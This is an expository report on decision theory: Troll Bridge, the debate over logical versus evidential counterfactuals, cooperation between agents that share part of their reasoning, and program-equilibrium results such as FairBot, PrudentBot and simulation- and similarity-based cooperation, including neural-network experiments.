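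Demski is bothered by this agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, as if she could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't mind that she stays, since she acts only on proofs and can't prove that her logic is consistent. He calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistency takes the place of the gene. It would lead her to cross, because an inconsistent system proves that crossing is a good idea, and it would also make the troll blow up the bridge. She adds "I cross" to what she knows, infers that her logic is inconsistent, and refuses to cross, just as the evidentialist in the smoking lesion story infers that she has the gene.

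### Whether staying is a mistake

An agent who reasons with probabilities should be able to weigh the risk, so Demski gives a version for an evidentialist who assigns probability one to whatever she can prove. She follows a "chicken rule" of performing any act to which she gives probability zero, which ensures that she can always condition on each act. Otherwise she takes the act with the higher expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes her cross.

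The proof works as before. Suppose she can prove that crossing yields −10. Then she expects −10 from crossing and would cross only under the chicken rule, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and she does get −10. By Löb's theorem, she can therefore prove without that supposition that crossing yields −10, so she stays. The sizes of the payoffs make almost no difference. Even if the explosion yielded only −0.000001 and a safe crossing yielded 10, she would stay, because she is certain of the explosion and gives no weight to the chance of crossing safely. An agent who learns from experience could do even worse. According to Demski, one built on logical induction might cross safely many times, getting 10 each time, and then discover the proof and never cross again.

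Some readers thought that the agent reasons correctly. One summarised her reasoning roughly as "if I cross, I must have proved my own consistency, so I must be inconsistent, so I had better not cross." Demski compared this to a chess player who can force checkmate by putting her queen in danger, but decides against it because she thinks that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. When questioned, he conceded that it is reasonable to expect further mistakes after a move that looks bad, but only if it looks bad for reasons other than the mistakes one expects to follow it. He allowed that the agent who acts only on proofs might meet this condition, but the probabilistic agent's reasoning still seemed to him "completely wrong".

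Another commenter said that the agent's conditionals are right for someone watching her but wrong for the agent. An observer who knows her program and sees her step onto the bridge should infer that her logic has failed and expect an explosion, but when she chooses, she should consider only what crossing would bring about. This is the logi-causalist's position, and it explains why people credit UCDT with the right answer. Demski, who has often defended EDT against similar objections, writes that his defences don't work against Troll Bridge.

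In the basic version, the test about deliberation supports crossing, because the consistency of PA doesn't depend on what the agent concludes, even though an inconsistency would act on her through her own search for proofs. The probabilistic version is harder, because the troll responds to *how* she reached her conclusion. The explosion then depends on her deliberation, so we can't simply say that the correlation bypasses it. A logi-causalist has to suppose that her algorithm outputs "cross" while holding fixed the probabilities that would have triggered the chicken rule. That supposition gives the sensible answer, but the test alone doesn't imply that she should make it.

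An updateless evidentialist would like to choose from the standpoint she had before seeing the proof. One commenter proposed a similar agent, who stops thinking or restores her earlier beliefs when she notices that a line of thought is dangerous. Demski objected that this assumes a solution to *logical* updatelessness, the problem of knowing how much of one's own reasoning to set aside. The proof is short, so she may have found it before she considers whether to stop. If she sets aside too much, she loses conclusions she needs and has no way to correct the error. So UEDT may yet recommend crossing, but nobody has shown how to specify the standpoint from which it would.

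UCDT's advantage also depends partly on a satisfactory definition of logical counterfactuals, which has yet to be found. The example that now counts in their favour began, in a form without a troll, as a counterexample to Garrabrant's proposal for deriving them from the lengths of proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents that earlier form more simply and fully.

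In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski describes two "easy" ways to pass. An agent can let her beliefs follow logic only loosely, or she can use counterfactuals of any kind, causal or logical. He wanted a solution in which the agent still assigns probability one to whatever she has proved. He suggested to a commenter on the earlier post that she should learn her counterfactuals from experience. If she has crossed many such bridges safely, she may expect to cross the next one safely, even if her logic implies the opposite. The commenter objected that such an agent would be ignoring conclusive evidence. Demski replied that any agent whose expectations entirely follow logical implication will refuse to cross, so a solution has to let expectations depart from logical implication somewhere.

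## Two agents who share only part of their reasoning

Logical counterfactuals give the sensible answer in Troll Bridge, but according to Kollin's argument, agents who use them still defect against everyone except exact copies. A logi-causalist who wants to keep that answer and avoid the defection can question whether the agents' whole algorithms have to match. Two programs may differ in almost every line and still call the same subroutine. If one agent's choice determines what that subroutine returns, it also determines part of what the other agent does.

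Nobody seems to have developed this idea into a full theory in print. The most detailed treatment appears to be a set of replies, each only a few paragraphs long, that Kollin considers in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*. He credits two of them to Caspar Oesterheld and Lukas Finnveden, and thinks that none of them rescues UCDT.

### Subroutines, principles and theorems

The easiest case to describe is two agents who share a subroutine. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence as a relation between systems that compute the same function, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that the results are identical "even counterfactually". Neither definition requires the function to cover everything the agent does. If two agents call the same module, they both compute it, so they both subjunctively depend on it. The restriction to exact copies comes from the FDT formula,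 in which the agent intervenes only on the function that returns her final decision. Extending FDT to agents who share only a subroutine therefore requires no new kind of dependence, but it requires a reason to let the agent intervene at a different node.

A defender of the logi-causalist view has to explain why an agent may treat the output of one shared function as up to her and the output of another as fixed. For example, any two agents who can count share a way of adding, but when making a choice, neither supposes that 2 + 2 might equal 5.

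A shared principle is harder to fit into the formalism. Two people may both hold that people shouldn't exploit those who reason as they do, but may have reached this view by different arguments and may apply it differently. The definition covers them only if somebody can state the principle as a function and show that both compute it.

A theorem about how certain reasoners decide raises another problem. Suppose that everyone who satisfies certain axioms provably cooperates in symmetric games, and that both players satisfy the axioms. If one player now supposes that she defects, she must also suppose either that the theorem is false or that she violates an axiom. If the theorem is false, she can no longer rely on the other player to cooperate. If she violates an axiom, the theorem still applies to him and he still cooperates. The second supposition seems more natural, just as a wrong answer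 to a sum suggests a slip and not a change in arithmetic. An exact copy of her would violate the same axiom, so it would defect under either supposition. With anyone else, the theorem helps her predict the other player's act but doesn't show that it depends on hers.

### Following the ideal on some problems only

Oesterheld uses Kollin's picture of a decision theory as a table of situations and acts, and divides the table into a simple part, which includes the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, and the rest. Two agents might follow the ideal theory perfectly on the simple part and each approximate it in her own way on the rest.

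```
                     ┌──> agent's act in the dilemma
ideal, simple part ──┤
                     └──> other's act in the dilemma

                     ┌──> agent's approximation ──> her other acts
ideal, the rest ─────┤
                     └──> other's approximation ──> his other acts
```

The entries in the simple part form one logical statement that both agents implement. A follower of UCDT who intervenes on this statement changes both acts, so she cooperates. Kollin finds the picture somewhat realistic, because acting on the ideal theory isn't that difficult in many idealised problems. The picture also avoids the difficulty about slips, because the agent makes no mistakes on these problems and so her output can't differ from what the ideal theory recommends.

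Kollin mainly objects that the division is as brittle as the original algorithms were. If one agent's simple part includes a single situation that the other's leaves out, they implement different statements and the link disappears. Each agent also has to be confident enough that their divisions match. He expects them not to match, since an agent with more computing power will probably follow the ideal on more problems.

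The agents could avoid having to agree on a boundary by treating each situation as its own part. Kollin replies that it isn't clear how to do this, particularly if situations vary continuously, and that agents who need to approximate may not have access to the complete, detailed list of situations. But two agents who play for the payoffs used here only need to be on the same row of the table, so they can do without the complete list.

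It is harder to say what a row includes. If it is as specific as FDT's node, which includes the agent's exact beliefs and observations, two separate agents will almost never share one. If it contains only the payoffs, they may share it, but then someone has to justify leaving out everything else, as with the twin's red hat.

Kollin also points out that most real decisions are messy, so agents will almost never follow the ideal with probability close to one when it matters. Breaking a complicated decision into simpler ones might help, but both agents would have to break it up the same way.

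Even if two agents each do what the ideal recommends 99% of the time, a logi-causalist's choice depends on where their errors arise. If the errors arise in the agents' reasoning, the two are approximators again and she defects, but errors in carrying out a shared decision wouldn't stop her from cooperating.

### Natural ways to approximate

The agents might also choose the same approximation because it stands out. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to find it natural. If some ways of simplifying a decision theory are Schelling points, two agents who developed separately could end up with nearly the same simplification.

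Kollin finds this plausible but thinks it helps the evidentialist more. A common way of approximating would raise the correlation between two followers of UEDT, and they could use all of that increase. Followers of UCDT would need a focal point precise enough to make their algorithms identical. Suppose everyone finds it natural to estimate expected utility from 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios. Two agents who do so will still run different calculations unless they draw the same scenarios.

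Kollin adds that agents with different resources have little reason to use the same approximation. An agent who could examine a million scenarios would have to give up accuracy to match one who can examine only a thousand. She might accept this if she chose as though she didn't know which of them had more computing power. But that only makes sense if she assigns enough probability to having been the weaker agent, and Kollin suspects that her willingness to do it would depend partly on her preferences as well as her decision theory. She may also not want to leave some of her computing power unused, as matching the weaker agent would require.

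Focal points could still matter to a logi-causalist when the stakes are lopsided. A convention that gave even a 1% chance of an exact match would be enough to justify cooperation between the twins in Yudkowsky and Soares, but it would be of little use in a game where the threshold is 1/3.

### Acting as if one were the ideal

Approximators can't work out all of the ideal theory's recommendations, but they know that their own approximations are downstream of it. Finnveden suggests that an agent who tries to do what ideal UCDT would recommend could therefore reason as if she were the ideal, with partial influence over the other player in proportion to how accurately he approximates it. If both players reasoned like this, it seems both would cooperate.

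Kollin isn't sure the influence would be real. If it isn't, the agents are only pretending to have it, and he sees no reason why they wouldn't defect. If it might be real, he thinks we have to ask how the other player reasons.

Suppose the other player is an ordinary approximator, who doesn't imagine being the ideal theory. The agent imagines that she is the ideal theory facing an approximator, while he is an approximator facing someone who acts as the ideal. Because their situations differ, changing what the ideal recommends in hers doesn't change what he does, so she defects. He defects too, because her choice doesn't depend on his approximation.

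If both players imagine being the ideal, and know this about each other, the argument is more complicated. Kollin credits it to Finnveden too.

1. The agent asks what the ideal theory would recommend against someone who imagines that he is the ideal.
2. The other player believes that he is in a game between two ideal players. Ideal players cooperate with each other, so she expects him to cooperate.
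3. Her own situation is a different one, since she is imagining an ideal player who faces an approximator. Changing the recommendation for that situation doesn't change the recommendation he follows.
4. She therefore defects, expecting to get 4 while he gets 0.
5. He reasons in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each.

The result depends on the agent's false belief that the other player will cooperate. She is supposed to know how he reasons, so she should see that he will go through the same steps and defect. She might then treat his defection as fixed and defect too, or she might notice that they are both asking what an ideal player should do against someone who imagines being the ideal. That question has one answer, so if she can change the answer, she changes both acts and should cooperate. Finnveden's suggestion, as Kollin presents it, doesn't specify which question each player is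 answering. The argument therefore gives good grounds for Kollin's conclusion that this way of approximating "does not ensure mutual cooperation", but it doesn't show that every version must end in defection.

In a footnote, he considers making the situations symmetric again by having each player set aside whether she is the approximator or the ideal. But she would then have to choose as though she didn't know how sophisticated her own reasoning was, which could make her later decisions worse. It would also work only if both players did it.

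### A module that works half the time

Kollin gives no figures for any of these proposals. The following example is original to this report. It separates how much reasoning two agents share from which part of it they choose.

Both agents contain the same module, which reads a description of the game and returns "cooperate" or "defect". The rest of their code is different. Each agent has probability s = 0.5 of doing what the module returns, and otherwise follows the toss of her own fair coin. Whether one agent uses the module is independent of whether the other does, and the coins are independent too. As before, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player gains 3. The agent hasn't worked out what the module returns and thinks the two outputs equally likely.

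| What the agent evaluates | Value of "cooperate" | Value of "defect" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Her final act, by intervening** | 1.5 | 2.5 | defect |
| **Her final act, by conditioning** | 1.875 | 2.125 | defect |
| **The module's output, by intervening** | 2.5 | 1.5 | cooperate |
| **The module's output, by conditioning** | 2.5 | 1.5 | cooperate |

If she intervenes on her final act, the other player's act stays the same, so defecting is better by 1. If she conditions on it, the evidence again passes through two unreliable links that each hold half the time, so the evidential gap g is s², or 0.25. This is below the threshold of 1/3, so she defects. She would cooperate only if s were above about 0.58.

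If she chooses the module's output, each player is more likely to cooperate by s when it returns "cooperate" than when it returns "defect". Her expected cost is therefore s × 1 and her expected gain is s × 3, which leaves her better off by

3s − s = 2s

With s at 0.5, that is 1 point. She cooperates whenever s is above zero.

These figures are the same as for two approximators who each follow the ideal theory three times in four. It was doubtful that an approximator could settle what the ideal theory recommends. But the module is part of the agent and runs while she deliberates, so its output is more plausibly up to her. An evidentialist also has to decide whether to condition on her final act or on the module's output, since the two give opposite answers.

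The case for choosing at the module is strongest when the rest of the agent's behaviour is random, because all of her reasoning then happens in the module. Suppose instead that each agent acts on private reasoning whenever she doesn't use the module. If she can choose what both the module and her private reasoning conclude, she does best when the module returns "cooperate" and her private reasoning concludes "defect", since only the module affects the other player. If both players do this, each cooperates half the time and gets 2 points on average, which is better than the 1 point from mutual defection but worse than the 3 points from full cooperation.

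Even this repair would fail if the agents could always overrule the module after seeing its output. If an agent sees the module return "cooperate" in the version with coins, the other player cooperates with probability 0.75 whatever she does, so she gains 1 point by overruling it. An evidentialist would overrule it too, because seeing the output has screened off the correlation. If both agents always have this option and use it in this way, the module no longer affects either of them. The repair therefore works only for agents who sometimes let the shared module's output decide what they do.

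### Which node the agent chooses

In reply to Kollin's essay, one reader said that an agent may draw her logical nodes as coarsely as her purposes require, which might justify treating the module as the agent's choice. The reader added that agents who care about different things may draw the nodes differently.

This seems right as a reply to the idea that any difference in code, however small, requires a separate node. But predictive usefulness doesn't single out the module in the example. One graph, with a node for the module and a node for each act, yields all four rows of the table. The rows differ only in where the agent intervenes or conditions, and her predictions are the same in each.

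The agent also can't make two acts depend on one node just by drawing them that way. Suppose she gives both players a single node and cooperates, while the other player gives them separate nodes and defects. She gets 0 and he gets 4, and her graph is wrong about him. Before she draws a shared node, she needs to know how he makes his decision, including where in the graph he places his own choice.

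*Operationalizing FDT* tries to make the choice of graph less subjective by deriving logical causation from conditional independence, which people also use to infer ordinary causal graphs from data. An agent first guesses how the logical facts are connected, then checks whether they have the independence relations the graph implies. If they don't, she revises the graph until they do. The post acknowledges that the first step relies on intuition and that a proper formalisation would eliminate it.

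To check for independence, she needs probabilities that aren't close to 0 or 1, so she may have to forget facts she already knows. The post suggests returning her model to an earlier state. If the model uses logical induction, she could go back to an earlier step of its calculation.

In the module example, the two acts are correlated, but they are independent once we know what the module returned. As with the two approximators, this pattern alone doesn't rule out an arrow from the agent's act to the module. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that several graphs may fit the same probabilities, but says richer graphs should rule out the wrong ones.

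Adding the agent's coin to the graph helps us work out whether the arrow runs from the module to her act or the other way. We learn nothing about the module from the coin alone. But if we learn that she cooperated although the coin came up "defect", we can infer that she followed the module and that it returned "cooperate". This fits a graph with arrows from both the coin and the module to her act, but not one with an arrow from her act to the module, because then we could learn something about the module from the coin alone.

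The independence relations therefore show that the module is upstream of both acts, but not that the agent chooses the module's output. An agent can apply the "do" operator to any node, and the probabilities don't determine which node is hers. *Operationalizing FDT* raises this question in its discussion of the smoking lesion, asking "what part of my algorithm do I identify with", but doesn't answer it.

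The post also proposes a measure closer to the idea of partly shared reasoning. Roughly, two logical facts depend on each other if their shortest proofs share some structure. Suppose proving what one program does takes 600 steps and proving what another does takes 500, but proving both takes only 900 because the two proofs share 200 steps about a common module. Those 200 steps measure the overlap. The measure allows for degrees, and an agent can use it even if she already knows both facts. The post suggests extending it to less rigorous arguments, since people are often confident of claims they haven't proved.

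But the overlap between two proofs is the same in both directions, so by itself it can't determine the direction of the causal arrows. A commenter also noted that it can't represent negative dependence, since having a proof of one fact never makes another fact harder to prove. Two proofs may also share many steps simply because both rely on arithmetic, so the agent would still need to know whether the shared steps include the part of her reasoning that she is deciding.

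A defender might instead choose the node by its results. The post's best-of-three problem shows why they might want a node further upstream than a single act. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a button at a cost of $1 to the agent, and she receives $1,000 if at least two copies press. If she is a causal theorist and is certain that both other copies will press, or that neither will, she saves $1 by not pressing. Her press would matter only if exactly one of the others pressed, which can't happen with identical copies. If she chooses for all three copies, pressing is worth $997 and not pressing is worth nothing.

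However, selecting a node because it produces the answer one wants is a weak defence. *Operationalizing FDT* holds that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason", but a commenter objected that the post compares theories largely by whether their verdicts on particular cases seem correct. The same objection applies to a logi-causalist who places her choice at the module only because she then cooperates. She needs an independent reason to think that the module's output is what she decides.

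### Comparing the repaired view with evidentialism

The repaired view differs from evidentialism, although the two may look the same in the example, where intervening on the module gives the same figures as conditioning on it. *Operationalizing FDT* helps to show where they differ by distinguishing two parts of a logical "do" operator. The first part cuts the links from whatever is upstream of the chosen node, and the second makes the agent forget what she has observed downstream of it.

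The agent needs to forget because of a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. An accurate predictor finds her stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he expects her to pay him on arrival. The rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. In an ordinary causal model, she can't already have observed the effects of a choice she hasn't made. But in this problem she is already in town when she decides, and she is there because of what her algorithm outputs. If she keeps the knowledge that she is in town, she reasons that paying only costs her 1. If she forgets it, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 0.

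| | Keeps downstream knowledge | Forgets downstream knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Cuts upstream links** | refuses to pay | pays |
| **Keeps upstream links** | refuses to pay (ordinary EDT) | pays |

An agent using either method in the right-hand column pays without any earlier commitment, and the post leaves open which to use. The methods differ only if the chosen node has something upstream of it. In the example, nothing is upstream of the module, so intervening cuts no links and gives the same result as conditioning.

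The two views disagree again if the agents always act on slightly different modules, each of which follows the same textbook argument imperfectly. The agents are then in the position of Kollin's two approximators. The evidentialist cooperates if the modules are accurate enough, but the logi-causalist defects because she cuts the link between the argument and her own module. The repair that helped different agents with identical modules therefore fails if the modules differ even slightly.

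She could respond by treating what the textbook argument supports as the thing she is choosing. If the agents had learned from slightly different textbooks, she could move her choice further upstream. If she always moves it above every common source of the correlation, she will have no relevant links to cut, and her figures will match those of an evidentialist who conditions on the same node. *Operationalizing FDT* makes a related observation about evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which agents promote the values of similar agents far away. It finds that an agent who keeps the upstream links is more likely to cooperate in this way than one who cuts them.

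But a logi-causalist has good reason to stop somewhere, because some upstream facts clearly aren't hers to choose. Suppose instead that the two agents inherited the same module from a common ancestor, who may have lived through a famine. If there was a famine, the module returns "cooperate" with probability 0.9, and the agent loses 2 points because of an inherited illness. If there wasn't, the module returns "cooperate" with probability 0.1, and she is healthy. The two histories are equally likely, and s is still 0.5.

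An evidentialist who conditions on the module's output values "cooperate" at 2.5 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.7 and "defect" at 1.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.3. She prefers "defect" because it would be good news about her health, unless she already knows something that screens off the connection. A logi-causalist who chooses the same output leaves the probability of a famine at one half, so her expected loss from the illness is 1 point either way. She values "cooperate" at 1.5 and "defect" at 0.5. The logi-causalist therefore cooperates and the evidentialist defects, which is the opposite of what they do when their modules merely resemble each other. This shows that the repaired view differs from evidentialism as long as the agent refuses to treat facts like the famine as part of her choice.

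*Operationalizing FDT* gives a purely logical case in which cutting the links matters. Early in her life, before she has heard of updatelessness, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't logically upstream of her death. If she forgets downstream facts but keeps the upstream links, she burns the $10, and if she cuts the links, she doesn't. The post gives some reason to doubt that the case could arise. In ordinary XOR blackmail, the agent learns the corresponding fact from a letter. The post's agents never update on observations, because they might then count the same evidence twice when one decision covers many copies. Without a letter, it is hard to see how she could prove such a thing unless burning the money really did bear on whether she dies.

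## Programs that can inspect each other

Two agents who share a module can cooperate through it only if each has some idea of how the other uses it. Game theorists have studied a setting in which agents can find this out by inspecting each other. In a *program game*, each player submits a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for her. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of *program equilibrium* in 2004. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, but so do some other pairs.

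### Recognising one's own text

The earliest cooperative solution is a program that later writers call CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 points each. A player who switches to any other program makes her opponent's CliqueBot defect, so she gets at most 1.

Now suppose one player adds a single space to her copy. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect and the players get 1 each. The two programs now compute different functions as well, so comparing texts instead of functions isn't to blame. The original cooperates with the original text and defects against the altered one, and the altered program does the reverse. Their tables of situations and acts therefore differ, which makes them different by Kollin's standard too.

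*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that someone from a different community might well write a slightly different CliqueBot. Howard and McAfee each invented the program in the 1980s, but their versions would defect against each other. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues), Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory.

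A player could give her program a list of other acceptable opponents. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) find this inelegant because the programmers have to do all the reasoning about whom to trust before the game starts.

### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues instead propose FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

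When two FairBots meet, the outcome is less obvious, because each acts on a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The outcome follows from Löb's theorem, which is also why the agent in Troll Bridge doesn't cross. The theorem is that PA proves X whenever it proves □X → X, where □X is the statement that PA proves X.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □X → X only for statements X that it also proves. This is surprising because □X → X means only that if there is a proof of X, then X is true, and one might expect a system to prove that about every statement.

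Suppose two programmers have written different versions of FairBot, Fair 1 and Fair 2. Let A be the statement that Fair 1 cooperates with Fair 2, and B the statement that Fair 2 cooperates with Fair 1.

1. Fair 2 cooperates if PA proves A. PA can establish this from Fair 2's code, so it proves □A → B. For the same reason it proves □B → A.
2. If PA proves "A and B", then it proves A and it proves B. PA can establish this too.
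3. Putting these together, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. So there is a proof of A, which Fair 2 finds, and a proof of B, which Fair 1 finds. Both cooperate.

The argument does not require the two programs to have similar code. Barasz and colleagues credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev and note that a shorter proof exists when the programs are identical. They give the longer one because it better shows how the cooperation works.

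The two versions don't need the same axioms either. It is enough that both versions' systems prove everything that some common system proves, that the common system can prove that they do, and that Löb's theorem holds for it. One version could even assume that PA is consistent while the other assumes that it is inconsistent. But a program with a false axiom might "prove" that a defector will cooperate, so it loses its protection against exploitation.

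The argument also assumes a great deal of computing power, since FairBot as described has infinitely many proofs to check. A finite version checks every proof up to some length and defects if it finds nothing. If the limit is high enough, a bounded form of Löb's theorem implies the same cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a system in full, measures proofs by their number of symbols, and verifies its results by computer.

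They also found a case in which the limit matters. A program searches for a proof that it is facing one particular opponent, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. When it meets a finite FairBot with the same limit, the search fails and it cooperates. But to prove that the program will cooperate, FairBot has to prove that no short proof exists for the program to find, and this proof may itself be too long. Whether it fits within the limit depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. If it doesn't fit, FairBot defects even though the program cooperates.

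### When the default is reversed

A finite FairBot defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates, whereas CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous. The argument is the same as the one showing that two FairBots cooperate, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, argue that even single games between such programs have counterintuitive outcomes. They left open what happens when a finite FairBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues answer this for their own proof system, in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its mirror image must therefore act in opposite ways when they meet. CupodBot is FairBot's mirror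 image, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

FairBot exploits CupodBot, even though their code differs only in which act is named where. Fair 1 and Fair 2 cooperate with each other but may have hardly a line in common. So resemblance between two programs is a poor guide to whether they will cooperate, which depends on how each one responds to facts about the other.

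### Opponents who would cooperate anyway

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn its player 4 points instead of 3. This is the same mistake as cooperating with Arbital's stone. Barasz and colleagues therefore describe a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

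For the second proof, PrudentBot needs PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Without that axiom, it couldn't prove that a FairBot defects against a defector, because an inconsistent PA would prove that the defector cooperates.

LaVictoire and colleagues argue that a program need not reward an opponent that cooperates no matter what. They jokingly compare such an opponent to a cold virus, which in a sense cooperates with the person it infects by not mutating into something worse. Nobody thinks that person should repay the virus by infecting her friends.

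PrudentBot's extra test partly replaces the logical counterfactual that a logi-causalist wants. It checks how the opponent treats a different program that really does defect, so PrudentBot doesn't have to suppose, contrary to fact, that its own code outputs "defect". How the opponent treats that program is an ordinary fact, and it is informative because the opponent responds to whatever code it receives.

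### Running the opponent's program

A program could also determine its opponent's move by simulating the opponent. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this regress with a program that with a small probability ε cooperates without simulating the opponent, and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it. Oesterheld likens it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

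Suppose two such programs meet and ε is 0.05. Each run has a one in twenty chance of cooperating outright, and otherwise starts another run. On average, the original run leads to a chain of 19 simulations, the last of which cooperates outright. The run that started that last simulation copies its cooperation, and so on back to the original run. Both programs therefore cooperate every time.

The program cooperates with certainty if the opponent's program always cooperates, but only with probability ε if it always defects. With the payoffs used here and ε = 0.05, always defecting earns the opponent 1 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.15 points, compared with 3 for always cooperating. Cooperating earns more points when the difference between the two probabilities, 1 − ε, exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 1/3 here. This is the evidentialist's rule again, but here a causal theorist can accept it, because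 the opponent's code physically determines the simulation's result.

The rule also tells us how large ε can be. The program is an equilibrium against itself whenever ε is at most 2/3.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, considers players who choose different kinds of program, where Löb's theorem also helps. Suppose FairBot meets the simulating program, and let X be the statement that the simulating program is certain to cooperate. If PA proves X, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The simulating program then either cooperates outright or copies a cooperating FairBot, so X is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X, and hence X. A finite FairBot with a high enough limit and the simulating program will therefore cooperate with each other. One searches for proofs and the other tosses a weighted coin and runs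 code, so it would be hard to describe them as two copies of one algorithm.

The table compares the four programs.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Simulating program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Same design, different code** | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| **Always cooperates** | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
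| **Always defects** | defects | defects | defects | cooperates with probability ε |

Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation to proof for practical reasons. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but one can still run it. Simulation also treats two programs alike if they behave alike.

The method is harder to extend to three players. A program that simulates each of the other two with probability 1 − ε will start 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which sets the depth of the simulations in advance. With shared randomness, simulating programs can achieve in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold her to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without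 shared randomness, simulating programs cannot achieve some of the equilibria Tennenholtz found.

### Seeing only a measure of difference

Players rarely get to read each other's complete code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied a weaker kind of inspection in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). Each player submits a policy, and each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are. The number may include random noise.

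Their main example uses the same payoffs as here. Each policy consists of one threshold, and it cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two policies' thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each policy and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

If both thresholds are 1, the distance is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, which makes the distance 0.1. Her own policy now cooperates when the noise is at most 0.8, which has probability 0.8, and her opponent's cooperates when the noise is at most 0.9. Her expected payoff is 1 − 0.8 + 3 × 0.9 = 2.9, down from 3. Lowering her threshold reduces her opponent's probability of cooperating by half as much as her own. Because one half is more than 1/3,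 the change lowers her expected payoff.

Every other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. At 0.5, each policy cooperates half the time and each player gets 2 points. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both policies always defect, which is also an equilibrium. The shape of the noise can also matter. If the noise is normally distributed and cooperation is worth only 2 to the other player, neither policy cooperates more than half the time in equilibrium.

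The main theorem is much more general and covers every two-player game. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium outcome under some measure of difference exactly when it gives each player at least her *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can hold her to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is the 1 point she can guarantee herself by defecting. The measure needs only two values, 0 and 1.

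The proof shows why this is less impressive than it sounds. It uses two policies that play the desired strategies when they receive 0 and punish the opponent when they receive 1. It then defines the measure as 0 when these two policies meet and as 1 when either of them meets anything else. The measure therefore performs the test that CliqueBot performs in its own program. It need not reflect similarity in any ordinary sense. In one of the paper's examples, the measure treats two policies that behave differently as alike, and two copies of one of them as different.

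Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues address this in a second theorem, which assumes that the measure treats both players alike, gives copies the lowest values, and reveals little about the opponent when its values are high. Under these assumptions, in symmetric games with additive payoffs, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. A network could learn the two acts too easily in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so they built a version in which cooperating and defecting are each represented by a complicated function. The payoffs depend on how close the networks' outputs are to these two functions. Mutual cooperation gives a payoff of −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks received a noisy measure of the average distance between their outputs.

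In 26 control runs, two networks started from random settings and took turns adjusting to each other. They generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. This makes sense because a network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does roughly the same.

In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to do well against a copy of itself and against a randomly generated opponent, which in this game means cooperating with the copy and defecting against the random opponent. The networks then adjusted to each other as in the control runs. In 26 runs they reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by only about 0.04.

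The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then less as they adjusted to each other. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also warn that learning to tell copies from random opponents may not prepare a network for an opponent that has trained to exploit it. So the experiments show that networks can learn such equilibria with some help, but they give little reason to expect agents to find them unaided.

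### How much inspection is enough

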